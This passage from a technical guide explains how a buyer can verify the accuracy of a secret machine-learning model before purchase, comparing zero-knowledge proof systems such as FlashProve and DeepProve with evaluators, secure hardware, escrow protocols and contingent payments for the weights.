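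Gold and colleagues describe these results as a baseline. JSTprove does not yet use lookup tables, and it rescales each product instead of the finished sum, so every multiplication needs a bit-by-bit range check. They plan to replace this method with lookup tables and a randomised check of whole matrix products. More usefully for a buyer, they publish each circuit design with a mathematical argument that it is correct, so that outsiders can audit it. JSTprove supports only fully connected layers, convolutions, ReLU and max-pooling, so a supplier would have to write the comparison with the labels and the count of correct predictions separately.

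Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) continue the work on trees in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, which covers models that add up the outputs of many small trees.

### One proof or many, and what the buyer learns

A single proof for all 1,760 images would avoid repeated hashing and make sumcheck more efficient, but the supplier usually has to split the work into batches because memory is limited.

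The simplest way to combine separate proofs is to put them in one folder. The buyer checks each proof, compares the revealed predictions with the labels and computes the accuracy. The buyer also has to check that every proof contains the same c and that each image in the sample appears exactly once. Without the second check, the supplier could replace the proof for a difficult image with a second copy of the proof for an easy one.

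South and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is an aggregation circuit that checks all the proofs and replaces them with a single proof. The predictions remain public, and the circuit can become quite large. They consider this useful mainly for posting results on a blockchain. The other is an additional circuit that reveals only the score, for which they report no timings.

A supplier can also hide the individual results without an aggregation circuit by passing a running total from batch to batch. In the first proof, the supplier counts the batch's matches and publishes a salted hash of the count. In the next proof, the supplier proves that it knows the number behind that hash, adds the new batch's matches, and publishes a hash of the new total. The last proof checks the final total against the threshold. The buyer sees the chain of hashes and one pass result. Each link adds only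 a few hundred constraints if the supplier uses the Poseidon hash.

How much the buyer can learn about the model depends on what the proofs reveal. For ten classes and 1,760 images, the upper limits are:

| What the buyer sees | Information, at most |
|---|---|
| All ten 8-bit outputs for each image | 140,800 bits |
| The predicted class for each image | about 5,850 bits |
| Whether each prediction is correct | 1,760 bits |
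| The total score | about 11 bits |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |

The classifier's weights take up 80 million bits, so these outputs contain far too few bits to reveal the model directly. They could still help someone train a copycat model, although South and colleagues consider this risk reduced for test benchmarks. If the supplier hides the predictions, the buyer cannot look for classes the model handles poorly, but the circuit can check a separate threshold for each important class.

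All of these options normally reveal the architecture. According to an abstract on a December 2025 news page of the IACR (2025), an association of cryptographers, earlier proof systems for convolutional networks disclose the number and order of layers, the size of the filters and the connections between layers. The abstract describes a new system that keeps these details secret. For 64 images on VGG16, proving took 30% longer than with the fastest system that reveals the architecture.

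### The proved score belongs to the quantised model

The proof covers only the arithmetic in the circuit, including every rounding step. If the supplier advertises the accuracy of a floating-point classifier but proves the accuracy of an 8-bit version, the proof does not establish the advertised accuracy. In the toy classifier, the third example would have scores of 9 and 10 without the division by 4, and the answer would be right. The original model therefore gets three out of three, while the circuit gets two.

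South and colleagues report that the outputs can differ from the original by a few percent when the supplier sacrifices precision for speed. They recommend adjusting the quantisation on the test set before starting the compute-intensive proofs. In a sale, the supplier has to make these adjustments on its own images instead, because the quantisation scales must be final before the draw.

To measure the gap, the supplier runs both versions on the same images and counts those that only one version gets right. If only the original is right on 90 of 10,000 images and only the circuit version is right on 40, the gap is (90 − 40)/10,000, or 0.5 points, with a standard error of about √(90 + 40)/10,000, or 0.11 points. Testing the two versions on separate sets of 10,000 images would give a standard error of about 0.39 points, which is too large to detect such a gap reliably. The comparison should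 use the circuit's exact rounding rules. It takes only minutes because it needs no proof.

Even a small drop in accuracy matters when the classifier is close to the threshold. If quantisation lowers its true accuracy from 92% to 91.5%, its chance of passing the 1,760-image test falls from 90% to about 69%. A shortcut that speeds up the proof but lowers accuracy can therefore increase the total proving time. *TeleSparse* removes some of a network's weights and narrows the range of its activations so that the lookup tables can be smaller. This cut proving time by 46% and memory by 67% but lowered accuracy by about one point. A 91% classifier would need about 7,400 test images instead of 1,760 to have the same chance of passing, so the total proving time would more than double even with the faster proofs.

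The buyer should also ask which version the supplier will deliver. In the running example, the supplier delivers the 8-bit file, and the buyer can reproduce the proved score exactly by running that file with the circuit's rounding rules. Ordinary software may use more precise scale factors or round to the nearest integer instead of rounding down, which would change some predictions near the boundary between classes. If the supplier delivers the floating-point original, the proof does not apply to it, and the buyer has to trust the supplier's claim about how far its accuracy is from the proved score.

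## Estimate the cost and compare it with other ways of checking

The supplier and the buyer pay for different parts of a proof. The supplier has a one-time cost K, for committing to the weights and preparing the keys, and then a cost p for each of the n test images. The buyer downloads a proof of size s for each image at speed b and spends time v checking it. If every image has its own proof, the times are:

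> Supplier: K + n · p
>
> Buyer: n · (s / b + v)

Multiplying each of these times by the machine's hourly price gives its cost. The supplier can measure p by proving five or ten images of its own, because the circuit does the same work for every image. Once the supplier has the sample, it can first run the model on it in ordinary software and start proving only if the score reaches the threshold.

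The weight commitment belongs in K, unless every proof hashes the weights again, which moves it into p.

### What a proof cost in 2022

For the smallest MobileNet that Kang and colleagues tried in 2022, preparing the keys took 94 seconds. Proving took 163 seconds per image, not counting the weight commitment, so 600 images would take 27 hours. The buyer would receive only 3.9 megabytes of proofs and could check them in about seven minutes.

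Their estimate of about $100 for the test, which includes the commitment and assumes a cheaper type of machine, comes to 16.7 cents per image. At that rate, the 1,760-image test in the running example would cost about $293. But the estimate is for a weak network, whose top five guesses included the correct label for only 59% of images. With their best network, 1,760 images would have taken one machine 50 days, even without the commitment.

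Kang and colleagues considered their costs high but acceptable for a financial or medical model. They cite an estimate of $85,000 for collecting a moderately sized dataset. Their accuracy tests, on 600 to 14,979 images, would add 0.1% to 2.9% to that. They also assume that a labelled test example costs more to obtain than to prove. If so, the buyer's images are the largest item in the budget.

### Proof systems in 2026

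Much of the recent progress has been on language models, so the published speeds are in tokens and not in images.

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured zkGPT, a proof system for the small language model GPT-2. On a machine with 192 processor cores and 755 gigabytes of memory, zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds needed to run the model. Proving time stopped falling at 16 threads because the threads were waiting for data from memory. Peak memory rose from 240.5 gigabytes for 64 tokens to 532.4 gigabytes for 256.

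Their own system, zkComposer, splits the network into groups of layers, and if necessary the text into stretches, and proves each part separately. Neighbouring parts share one masked commitment to the values that pass between them. The supplier makes these commitments one after another and can then prove all the parts at once. Proving them in parallel was up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT on GPT-2 and up to 3.25 times faster than zkCNN on three image classifiers. Proving them in sequence instead reduced peak memory on GPT-2 by up to 8.1 times. For an accuracy test, the memory saving may matter more than the speed, because a supplier with 1,760 images to prove can already keep many cores busy by working on several images at a time, if they fit in memory.

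Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, proved GPT-2 at about 174 tokens a minute and Gemma 3, a small Google model, at about 86. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855. Gailly and colleagues describe DeepProve as 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art, but such ratios depend heavily on the machine and the length of the text. The zkGPT measurement above works out at 26 tokens a minute, about a seventh of DeepProve's 174 on GPT-2.

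The largest step came in November 2026 with FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights.

| System and model | Hardware | Proving speed | Checking | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
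| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 192 cores, 755 GB of memory | 26 tokens a minute | | about 1,560 times the time to run the model on the same machine |
| zkComposer, GPT-2 | same as zkGPT in each comparison | up to 6.84 times zkGPT's | | zkGPT |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | not distributed | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 s | 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | not distributed | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 s | 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems |
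| DeepProve, distributed | several machines | up to 1,855 tokens a minute | | |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | one H100 graphics card, 24 cores, 290 GB of memory | about 6,600 tokens a minute | 17 s per request | 70 to 95 times the graphics-card time of an ordinary run |

*Speeds on different hardware are not directly comparable*

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, and only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights are active for any one token. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, explains that FlashProve's proof covers only the experts that ran and the choice of experts, so the work grows with the active weights. The 232 gigabytes of weights stay in the computer's main memory, and the prover loads them onto the graphics card one segment at a time. Requests in the same batch share the data for checking the weight commitment.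 A single request takes about 58 seconds, whereas a batch of 24 takes about 223, or 9.3 seconds per request. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 123 tokens a second for batches of 64, but batches of that size are unreliable on cards with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The only earlier proof for the same model, made by a system called VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. 孙 adds that the proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took about 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a single DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, which explains part of the difference from FlashProve but not the roughly 5,000-fold difference in proof size.

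### What FlashProve's figures cover

The 110 tokens a second include every token in the request, and most of those are part of the question. In the main test, as 孙 describes it, each proof checks only the first output token after the prompt and shows that the committed model gives that token the highest score. For a buyer counting correct answers, the useful figure is one proved answer every 9.3 seconds.

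The overhead of 70 to 95 times is relative to vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM on eight H100 cards. Per card, proving a batch took 72 times as long as vLLM needed to process the same prompts, and 94 times as long as vLLM at the highest load tested. The two did not compute exactly the same thing, because vLLM ran an 8-bit floating-point version of the model, while FlashProve proved an integer version that the team had converted from public 4-bit weights.

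An answer from a provider's ordinary server may therefore differ from the proved one, just as a quantised classifier can disagree with its original.

A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, including the question. This limit is probably not fundamental. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the startup Attestable, which has also tested its own system on a single H100, lists a 16,000-token window among that system's temporary limits. FlashProve remains a research prototype, and Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab.

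### A 600-question test

Suppose the supplier sells a language model like Llama 4 Maverick instead of an image classifier, and the buyer tests it on 600 multiple-choice questions. Each question fits into 1,024 tokens and the answer is one letter, so the proof only needs to check one output token per question.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights, once | | 39 minutes |
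| Prove 600 answers | 600 · 1,024 tokens / 110 per second | 1.6 hours |
| Download the proofs | 600 · 18.78 MB | 11.3 GB |
| Check them one after another | 600 · 17 seconds | 2.8 hours |

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the supplier's 2.2 hours cost about $7. In 2022, proving the same number of predictions from a tiny image classifier cost about $100. Answering the 600 questions without a proof would take about 78 seconds of graphics-card time.

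The buyer can reduce the 2.8 hours of checking, without any new cryptography, by checking many proofs at once. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that checking one proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. If the buyer gives each thread its own proof, and memory doesn't slow the threads down, 24 proofs take about 21 seconds and all 600 take about nine minutes.

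The supplier could also shrink the 11.3 gigabytes by aggregating the proofs. Wang gets proofs of constant size by letting each proof verify others. This adds work for the supplier, since the aggregating circuit must reproduce the checks, which take 3.5 hours on a single thread for 600 proofs. A buyer can download the separate proofs in a quarter of an hour at 100 megabits a second, so aggregation is hardly worth it for a single buyer. It makes more sense when thousands of people want to check the same claim.

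A test with 1,760 questions, which leaves less to luck, takes 4.6 hours to prove and 33 gigabytes to store.

Proving the ten-million-weight image classifier should take much less computation, but the published figures for such networks come from older or less specialised software. At zkCNN's 88 seconds per image for VGG-16, 1,760 images take 43 hours. At the speeds Lycklama and colleagues measured for VGG-16 and MobileNet, including the Artemis commitment, the same images take 10 to 22 days on one machine. Proving can be much faster than this. A single FlashProve request covers about a thousand times as many multiplications as the entire test would need if the classifier used each weight once per image. That ratio doesn't predict the speedup, because a convolutional network does more multiplications and much of the proving work goes into rounding and ReLU. Still, a supplier with a good prover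 for graphics cards should be able to finish in hours, perhaps minutes.

### Long written answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Suppose a question has 200 tokens and the answer has 500. If the supplier proved every new token as a separate prediction, the model would read 200 tokens for the first one, 201 for the second, and so on up to 699, for a total of 224,750 tokens. Gailly and colleagues avoid this by proving a single pass over the first 699 tokens of the finished text, along with a check that each answer token is the one the model would have chosen.

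FlashProve works in a similar way. According to 孙, checking every token of the reply did not take measurably longer than checking one. The speed was 39.1 reply tokens a second, which implies replies of about 360 tokens.

Long answers still take longer to prove. Models that reason at length can write answers of 10,000 tokens, and 600 of those would bring the test to at least six million tokens. At 110 tokens a second, proving them would take 15 hours instead of 1.6. The real figure would be higher because the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. Answers of this length also don't fit into FlashProve's 1,024 tokens.

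However, the overhead relative to an ordinary run might be lower when the model writes an answer. Anthropic's baseline is the time to read a prompt, which a graphics card does quickly because it can process all the tokens at once. Writing takes longer per token, but the prover handles the finished answer much as it does a prompt.

Written answers also raise two problems that multiple-choice questions do not, and one is randomness. Most services pick at random among the likelier tokens, so a check that each token has the highest score would reject their answers. The supplier could switch the randomness off for the test, but the buyer will use the model with it on. If the proof allows any likely token, the supplier can generate a hundred answers to each question and prove only the best one. To prevent this, the random choices have to come from a seed that the supplier cannot influence, and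 the proof has to show that the supplier used it.

The other problem is marking answers that can't simply be compared with a label, such as essays or code. If the buyer marks them, the supplier has to trust the buyer's judgement. If another language model marks them, that model needs a proof too, unless its weights are public and both parties can run it.

### Proving only some of the predictions

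A buyer who is allowed to see the model's predictions can avoid most of the proving work. For customers who buy predictions one at a time, Kang and colleagues suggest that the provider prove only a random selection. If 366 randomly chosen predictions are all genuine, the customer can be confident that no more than about 1% of the whole set is false. They estimated that this would cost $61, regardless of the set's size.

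The same idea works for an accuracy test. The supplier publishes its predictions for 10,000 test images, and the buyer then picks 366 of them at random for the supplier to prove. The supplier fails the test if it cannot prove even one. If the threshold is 9,100 correct answers, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get about 9,000, so a dishonest supplier would have to falsify around 100 predictions. The chance that 366 random checks miss all of them is about 2.4%. Random variation in the score raises the overall chance of a false pass to about 4.5%. A model with a true accuracy of 92% passes almost every time.

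That is a better test than the full proof on 1,760 images, which an honest supplier with a 92% accurate model fails one time in ten, and it takes about a fifth of the proving work. But the buyer has to label 10,000 images, and the supplier has to reveal 10,000 predictions before payment. A supplier who worries about copycat models may prefer the full proof.

### An outside evaluator

The supplier can also give the weights to an independent evaluator, who signs a contract to keep them secret, runs the test and reports the score. Constantin notes that independent evaluators already test AI labs' models. The computation takes minutes. Most of the cost is the evaluator's fee and lawyers' time on the contract.

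The evaluator should receive the salt along with the weights, recompute c and put it in the report, so that the buyer can match the delivered file to the score. An evaluator who can only send questions to the supplier's server cannot make this check. Pogorelec points out that evaluators currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. FlashProve could help them confirm this without seeing the weights.

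With this method, unlike with a proof, the supplier never needs to see the test images, so the evaluator can reuse them for the next supplier as long as the reported scores don't reveal too much. Since each image costs almost nothing to test, the evaluator can use the whole pool of 100,000. A model with 90% accuracy would then score above about 90.2% only one time in twenty, and a supplier whose model has 90.5% accuracy would almost always pass. With a proof, that supplier would need a sample of tens of thousands of images.

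The weakness is that both parties depend on one organisation. The supplier must trust that nobody there will copy a ten-megabyte file, which is small enough to email. The buyer must trust that the evaluator is competent and that whoever pays the fee has no influence on the score. If the evaluator makes a mistake, the buyer cannot notice it before using the model.

### Secure hardware

Some processors and graphics cards can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. This signed statement is an attestation, and it lets someone far away check which program is running. The test then works as follows:

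1. The supplier and the buyer agree on a short test program, and both read its source code.
2. A machine starts the program in its protected area and sends both parties an attestation.
3. Both compare the attested hash with the hash of the program they read.
4. The supplier sends the weights and the salt, and the buyer sends the images and labels, all encrypted so that only the program can read them.
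5. The program recomputes c, runs the model, counts the correct answers, and returns c, a hash of the test set and "pass" or "fail", signed with a key that the attestation covers.

This method is very attractive for a small classifier. The run takes little longer than an ordinary one, so the parties can use all 100,000 images and get the same precision as an outside evaluator, without revealing the weights to anyone or the images to the supplier. Nobody has to build a circuit, and the program can run the original floating-point model instead of a quantised copy, so the model scored is the one advertised. The program can also keep the architecture secret. To score long answers from a language model, with randomness and a second model to mark them, the parties need only a longer program.

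The drawback is that the buyer has to trust the chip. The manufacturer must keep its signing keys safe, and the chip must have no flaws that let other software read the protected area. Physical access is a particular danger. Researchers have recovered attestation keys from server processors by attaching a probe to the memory bus. With such a key, a supplier could sign a perfect score for a test it never ran. A buyer who owned the machine could use a similar attack to read the weights.

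The machine should therefore belong to a third party, such as a large cloud company, which has little reason to attack its own hardware over the sale of one classifier. Even then, if someone extracts the chip's key three years later, a judge can no longer tell an old attestation from a forged one unless somebody recorded the real one at the time of the test.

AI companies are interested in secure hardware for their own reasons. Anthropic has described it as one way to protect its model weights from capable attackers and to prove that sensitive user data stay private, but calls its work an early sketch.

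### Rerunning by a second party

In the simplest arrangement, the supplier publishes its predictions, and a second party with a copy of the weights reruns some or all of them. The 8-bit classifier gives identical results under fixed rounding rules, but a language model can give slightly different results on different graphics cards. *TOPLOC* handles these differences with a compact hash of the model's intermediate values that changes little when only the rounding differs. In its tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. Checking the hash requires recomputing the intermediate values, so the checker needs the weights.

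Rerunning costs about as much as the original test. Like an outside evaluation, it reveals the weights to a second party, but that party needs less expertise because it only has to reproduce a published result. The buyer still has to trust the second party not to collude with the supplier. Rerunning is therefore most useful for public models, where the buyer can rerun the test itself.

The supplier and the buyer could also run the test together by multiparty computation. Kang and colleagues found that the versions that withstand cheating are impractical, citing up to 550 gigabytes of traffic and 657 seconds of computation per example on small datasets. At that rate, 1,760 images would take 13 days and 968 terabytes. Weaker protocols are faster. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes one that is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge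 method on a single pass of Llama-2-7B, but the two methods' guarantees differ.

### Which method to choose

| Method | Whom or what the buyer must trust | Who else sees the weights | Cost of a 1,760-image test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | the cryptography and the circuit's code | nobody | hours to weeks of computing, depending on the prover |
| Outside evaluator | the evaluator's honesty and skill | the evaluator | minutes of computing, plus a fee and a contract |
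| Secure hardware | the chip maker, the machine's owner and the test program | nobody, unless the protection fails | minutes of computing, plus an audit of the program |
| Second party reruns | the second party | the second party | minutes of computing |
| Multiparty computation that withstands cheating | the cryptography and the code | nobody | days of computing and hundreds of terabytes of traffic, at 2021 speeds |

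For the sale of a single ten-megabyte classifier, the best choice is probably secure hardware on a neutral cloud machine, or an evaluator both parties already trust. Both are cheaper than a proof and allow a much larger test.

A proof is worth its price when the parties cannot agree on anyone to trust, or when the weights are valuable enough that someone would attack a chip to get them. It is also better suited to a claim that many strangers want to check over several years, because the supplier pays for the proving once and each additional buyer needs only a download and a few minutes of checking.

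## Exchange the proof, the payment and the model

Even with a good proof system, both parties take risks. The buyer must reveal labelled images that can never test this supplier again, the supplier must pay for the proving, and at the end one side must hand over the money or the weights before the other does. An escrow service can deal with the first two risks by holding deposits from both parties and paying them out by fixed rules. It can be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that nobody can stop or change midway.

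### The escrow protocol

Kang and colleagues set the deposits according to three costs: E for obtaining one labelled test image, Z for proving one prediction, and P for making a prediction without a proof. They assume E is the largest and P the smallest. Suppose E is $1, Z is 17 cents (close to their 2022 estimate) and P is a hundredth of a cent. The buyer brings N = 2,000 images. The supplier will preview N₁ = 240 of them, and the proof will cover the other N₂ = 1,760.

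1. The supplier publishes the proof keys and the commitment c. The buyer publishes a hash of the test set.
2. Each side deposits 2 · N · E, or $4,000, plus a small fee ε for the escrow service.
3. The supplier picks 240 images at random, and the buyer sends them. A buyer who refuses loses the deposit to the supplier.
4. The supplier runs the model on them and either continues or withdraws.
5. If the supplier continues, the buyer sends the other 1,760 images. From now on, a supplier who quits loses the deposit.
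6. The supplier sends the proofs, with the model's outputs.
7. The escrow service moves the money according to the score.

| Outcome | What the buyer pays | What the supplier pays |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer refuses to send the preview | $4,000 | |
| Supplier withdraws after the preview | 2.4 cents (N₁ · P) | |
| Supplier quits later or misses the threshold | | $4,000 |
| Supplier reaches the threshold | $598 (2 · (N₁ · P + N₂ · Z)) | |

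*Payments from one party to the other, without the fee*

The payment for a pass is twice the supplier's costs, so a supplier that passes earns about $299 on the test. A supplier whose model is 92% accurate passes nine times in ten and forfeits $4,000 when it fails, so it loses an average of about $131 per test. The profit on the sale has to cover that loss.

Either side might also stop answering. To settle who stopped, the buyer sends the images encrypted and publishes the key only after the supplier publishes a signed receipt. Whoever misses a step loses the deposit. *PrivaDE* uses the same kind of penalty in its data marketplace.

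### Why the supplier may withdraw

The buyer collects $4,000 if the model fails, so a dishonest buyer has a reason to bring bad images. The preview protects the supplier because the buyer must commit to the whole set before the supplier draws the preview images from it. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, a 92% model would get about 199 of the 240 preview images right instead of 221, and the supplier would withdraw.

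Smaller tricks are harder to detect from the preview score. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the expected score drops by only about four images, which is well within chance variation, but the model would then fail on the remaining 1,760 images about nine times in ten. The supplier should therefore inspect the roughly 24 preview images that the model was marked wrong on, since about five of them would have plainly false labels.

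### What the stake prevents

A supplier can withdraw almost for free and keep 240 labelled images worth $240. Buyers who apply the 1% rule for failures would soon avoid a supplier that did this repeatedly, but the supplier could return under a new name.

The stake makes it expensive for a supplier to register under a new name. Before joining the marketplace, a supplier must deposit 1,000 · N₁ · E for each model, which is $240,000 here. Collecting images worth that much would take about a thousand withdrawals, and the 1% rule would exclude the supplier long before then. The rule works best if the marketplace keeps an excluded supplier's stake, because if it returns the money, a new name costs only the interest lost on the deposit.

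Kang and colleagues also require the transaction to be worth more than the stake, so a $240,000 stake rules out selling a $20,000 classifier. A preview of 20 images would reduce the stake to $20,000 but would catch only crude cheating.

A supplier could also improve its record with fake successes, by testing against a friend who poses as a buyer. To keep its withdrawal rate at 1%, it needs 99 successes for each withdrawal, and every fake run costs both fees. Kang and colleagues set the fee ε at N₁ · P / 99, so that 99 fake runs cost twice as much as one withdrawal pays. In the example, the fee is less than 5 cents, which looks far too low because the buyer loses $240 of images. Basing the fee on E instead of P would raise it to $2.42 and the cost of 99 fake runs to $480. An escrow service that requires valid proofs would add about $299 of computing to each run.

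### What withdrawals do to the evidence

Kang and colleagues also describe a simpler version without a preview, in which the buyer sends all the images at once and the supplier may still withdraw. This version is risky for anyone who relies on the result later. The supplier can compute the score in seconds and continue only if it is high enough, so every completed test is a pass.

The 5% limit on false passes still protects the buyer who took part. But a stranger who sees only the finished proof can't tell whether it came from the first attempt or the twentieth, and a weak model will eventually pass after enough attempts. The escrow service should therefore publish every withdrawal next to the model's commitment.

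Honest suppliers can break the 1% rule too. A model with 92% accuracy fails the 1,760-image test one time in ten, so its supplier would soon break the rule. By the normal approximation, cutting its failures to one in a hundred takes a test of about 3,200 images.

Even with the preview, the deposit does not deter every supplier. If the model sells for $250,000, a supplier whose model is just under 90% accurate can expect to gain about $12,500 from trying, against an expected loss of $3,800. The deposit would have to be about $13,200 to deter it. A supplier with an 89% model passes only about 0.2% of the time, so it can expect to gain at most $500 and has no reason to try. The protocol is good at keeping out poor models but weaker against near misses, which do the buyer less harm.

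### Swapping the model for the payment

After a successful test, the buyer wants the weights. *Zero Knowledge Contingent Payments for Trained Neural Networks* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes a deadlock in which a buyer who receives the model first may refuse to pay, and a supplier who is paid first may send nothing or an inferior model. The paper adapts a method that the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed in 2011. In Bitcoin Core's *zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016), Maxwell reports the first such trade, in which he bought the solution to a 16-by-16 sudoku for 0.10 bitcoin.

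The idea is to reduce the sale of a file to the sale of a short key. For the classifier, it works like this:

1. The supplier picks a random key k, encrypts the weights and the salt with it, and sends the buyer the encrypted file z and the hash h of the key.
2. The supplier proves that z is an encryption, under a key whose hash is h, of the weights and salt behind c.
3. The buyer checks this proof and locks the price in a transaction that pays the supplier for revealing a key with hash h.
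4. The supplier claims the money, which means publishing k.
5. The buyer reads k from the blockchain and decrypts the file.

If the supplier never claims the payment, the buyer gets it back after a set time, such as a day. Neither side can end up with both the money and the model, as long as the supplier claims early enough for the network to record this before the refund opens.

The encryption has to take few constraints in a circuit. *ZKCPlus* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2021) adds a different secret number to each number in the file. With the toy classifier's modulus of 1,009, adding the secret numbers 412, 87, 903 and 655 to the weights 3, −2, −1 and 5 gives 415, 85, 902 and 660. The scheme generates the secret numbers by applying a block cipher, a keyed scrambling function, to a counter, so the buyer can recompute all of them from k. The circuit has to recompute them too. The cipher raises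 a number to the fifth power 110 times, which takes 330 constraints per secret number, or about 106 million for the classifier's 322,581 packed weights.

That is the only part of delivery that takes much computation, and the amount does not depend on the size of the test set. Li and colleagues measured both parts separately, with 24 processor threads for the supplier and six for the buyer.

| Model | Step | Supplier's time | Buyer's time | Data sent |
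|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, 8,620 weights | Prove one test image | 0.79 s | 0.14 s | 51 KB |
| | Prove delivery | 0.95 s | 0.11 s | 211 KB |
| VGG-16, 15 million weights | Prove one test image | 6.15 min | 57 s | 81 KB |
| | Prove delivery | 6.13 min | 18.5 s | 298 MB |

At these speeds, proving delivery of the ten-million-weight classifier would take around four minutes. Proving the VGG-16 network's accuracy on 1,760 test images would take seven and a half days, and the buyer would need another 28 hours to check the proof. A supplier could use a faster accuracy prover and keep this delivery proof, as long as both proofs refer to the same commitment.

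Li and colleagues let the buyer send one test image after another until the results are convincing. The two sides should still agree on the number of images and the threshold in advance, because a buyer who stops as soon as the score looks good will accept too many weak models.

The proof system in the original sudoku trade needed a trusted setup. Maxwell saw no real problem in letting the buyer run it, since the buyer had no reason to help the seller forge a proof. Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues later showed in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* that a buyer can exploit this role to learn part of the goods without paying. Li and colleagues' system needs no trusted setup.

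The blockchain makes k public, so the supplier should send the encrypted file only to the buyer and use a new key, with a new delivery proof, for each customer. The supplier can reuse the same accuracy proof. The exchange doesn't stop the supplier from selling the weights again to a competitor, so a buyer who wants exclusive rights needs a contract.

*FairSwap*, an earlier design that Li and colleagues discuss, takes much less computation because it avoids the heavy proof. The buyer pays into a smart contract, receives the goods, and can then submit a short proof of misbehaviour if the goods are wrong. But the buyer has to notice the problem and complain, and the fee for checking the short proof on the blockchain grows with its size.

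Maxwell thinks such automatic exchanges are most useful for frequent payments too small to take to court, and for very large deals in which legal remedies are too slow, too public or unreliable across borders. For a mid-priced classifier sold between two firms in one country, having a lawyer hold the money is probably enough.

### Testing an add-on before its release

Sometimes the secret is only a small addition to a public model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to customise a language model without changing its weights. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a large matrix W. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the output becomes Wx + BAx. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and outputs and the narrow side of A and B is 8, W has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536.

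*ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) addresses a contributor who has trained such an add-on and will not release it before payment is certain. The user runs the public model on the test data. At each layer with an add-on, the user sends x to the contributor, who returns the update BAx. The user adds it to Wx and continues. Afterwards the contributor proves that each update came from the declared matrix products, and the user rejects the whole add-on if any proof fails.

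This greatly reduces the proving work because the public model never enters the circuit. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and 80 add-on modules, preparing the circuits took an average of 55 seconds per module and proving took 47. One machine doing both steps for each module in turn would need a little over two hours. Checking took one to two seconds per module. These timings are for three inputs of five tokens each, which are enough to show that the add-on fits the model but provide almost no evidence of its accuracy.

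A longer test would let the user recover the add-on without paying. The proofs hide A and B, but the user sees every x and every BAx. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 independent vectors x and their updates are enough to solve for BA, and anyone who has BA can use the add-on. Each token supplies one vector, so 600 questions of 100 tokens would supply 60,000, far more than enough. The contributor has to keep the test very short or hide the updates. Hiding them would mean proving the public model's layers as well.

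Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing commits the user to the values of x. This hardly matters to the user, who computed them, but an outsider cannot tell whether they came from the stated public model. The paper names a commitment to these values as the most immediate next step. In a sale, the contributor should also commit to A and B before the test, so that the user can compare them with the released file.

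### The check on receipt

However the weights arrive, the buyer should test the file before using it or releasing any remaining payment.

First, the buyer packs the delivered weights in the agreed order, hashes them with the delivered salt, and compares the result with the value c in the accuracy proof. For ten megabytes this takes seconds. If the values differ, the buyer should check the file format and the salt, and reject the file if they still differ. A judge can repeat the comparison using only the supplier's signed messages, the proof and the file.

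Next, the buyer reruns the test examples using the circuit's rounding rules. The proof has already established the score, but the hash covers only the secret files, so the rerun is needed to check the buyer's software. That software may crop images differently, swap two classes or round to the nearest integer when the circuit does not. If c matches but the predictions do not, the error is in the software or the published settings. The buyer can rerun all 1,760 images on a small classifier. For a large language model, a few dozen prompts will reveal most such mistakes, although small differences between graphics cards can change an occasional answer.

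A buyer who saw only "pass" cannot compare individual predictions, but the total must still reach 1,605. The supplier no longer has any reason to hide its list of predictions, so it can hand the list over with the weights.

Finally, the buyer can run the model on the other 98,240 images in the pool, which was impossible before the sale. This test measures the accuracy with a standard error of less than 0.1 points. It would catch the occasional 89% model that was lucky on 1,760 images, so the contract could let the buyer hold back part of the price until the test is done.

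### When the model stays with the supplier

Many suppliers never deliver their weights. The customer sends images to a server and pays for the predictions, so the customer has no file to hash. South and colleagues warn that a vendor could tune a model for safety, publish its test results and then serve the untuned version because it performs better. They compare this danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

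To fix this, the supplier proves each reply against the same commitment c as the accuracy proof. The customer checks that each proof is valid, that it contains the right image and reply, and that its commitment is the one from the test. In high-risk uses, such as medical decisions, the customer may want to wait for the proof before acting. For other uses, South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove", in which the reply arrives at once and the proof follows. The supplier only has to keep the inputs and outputs until then.

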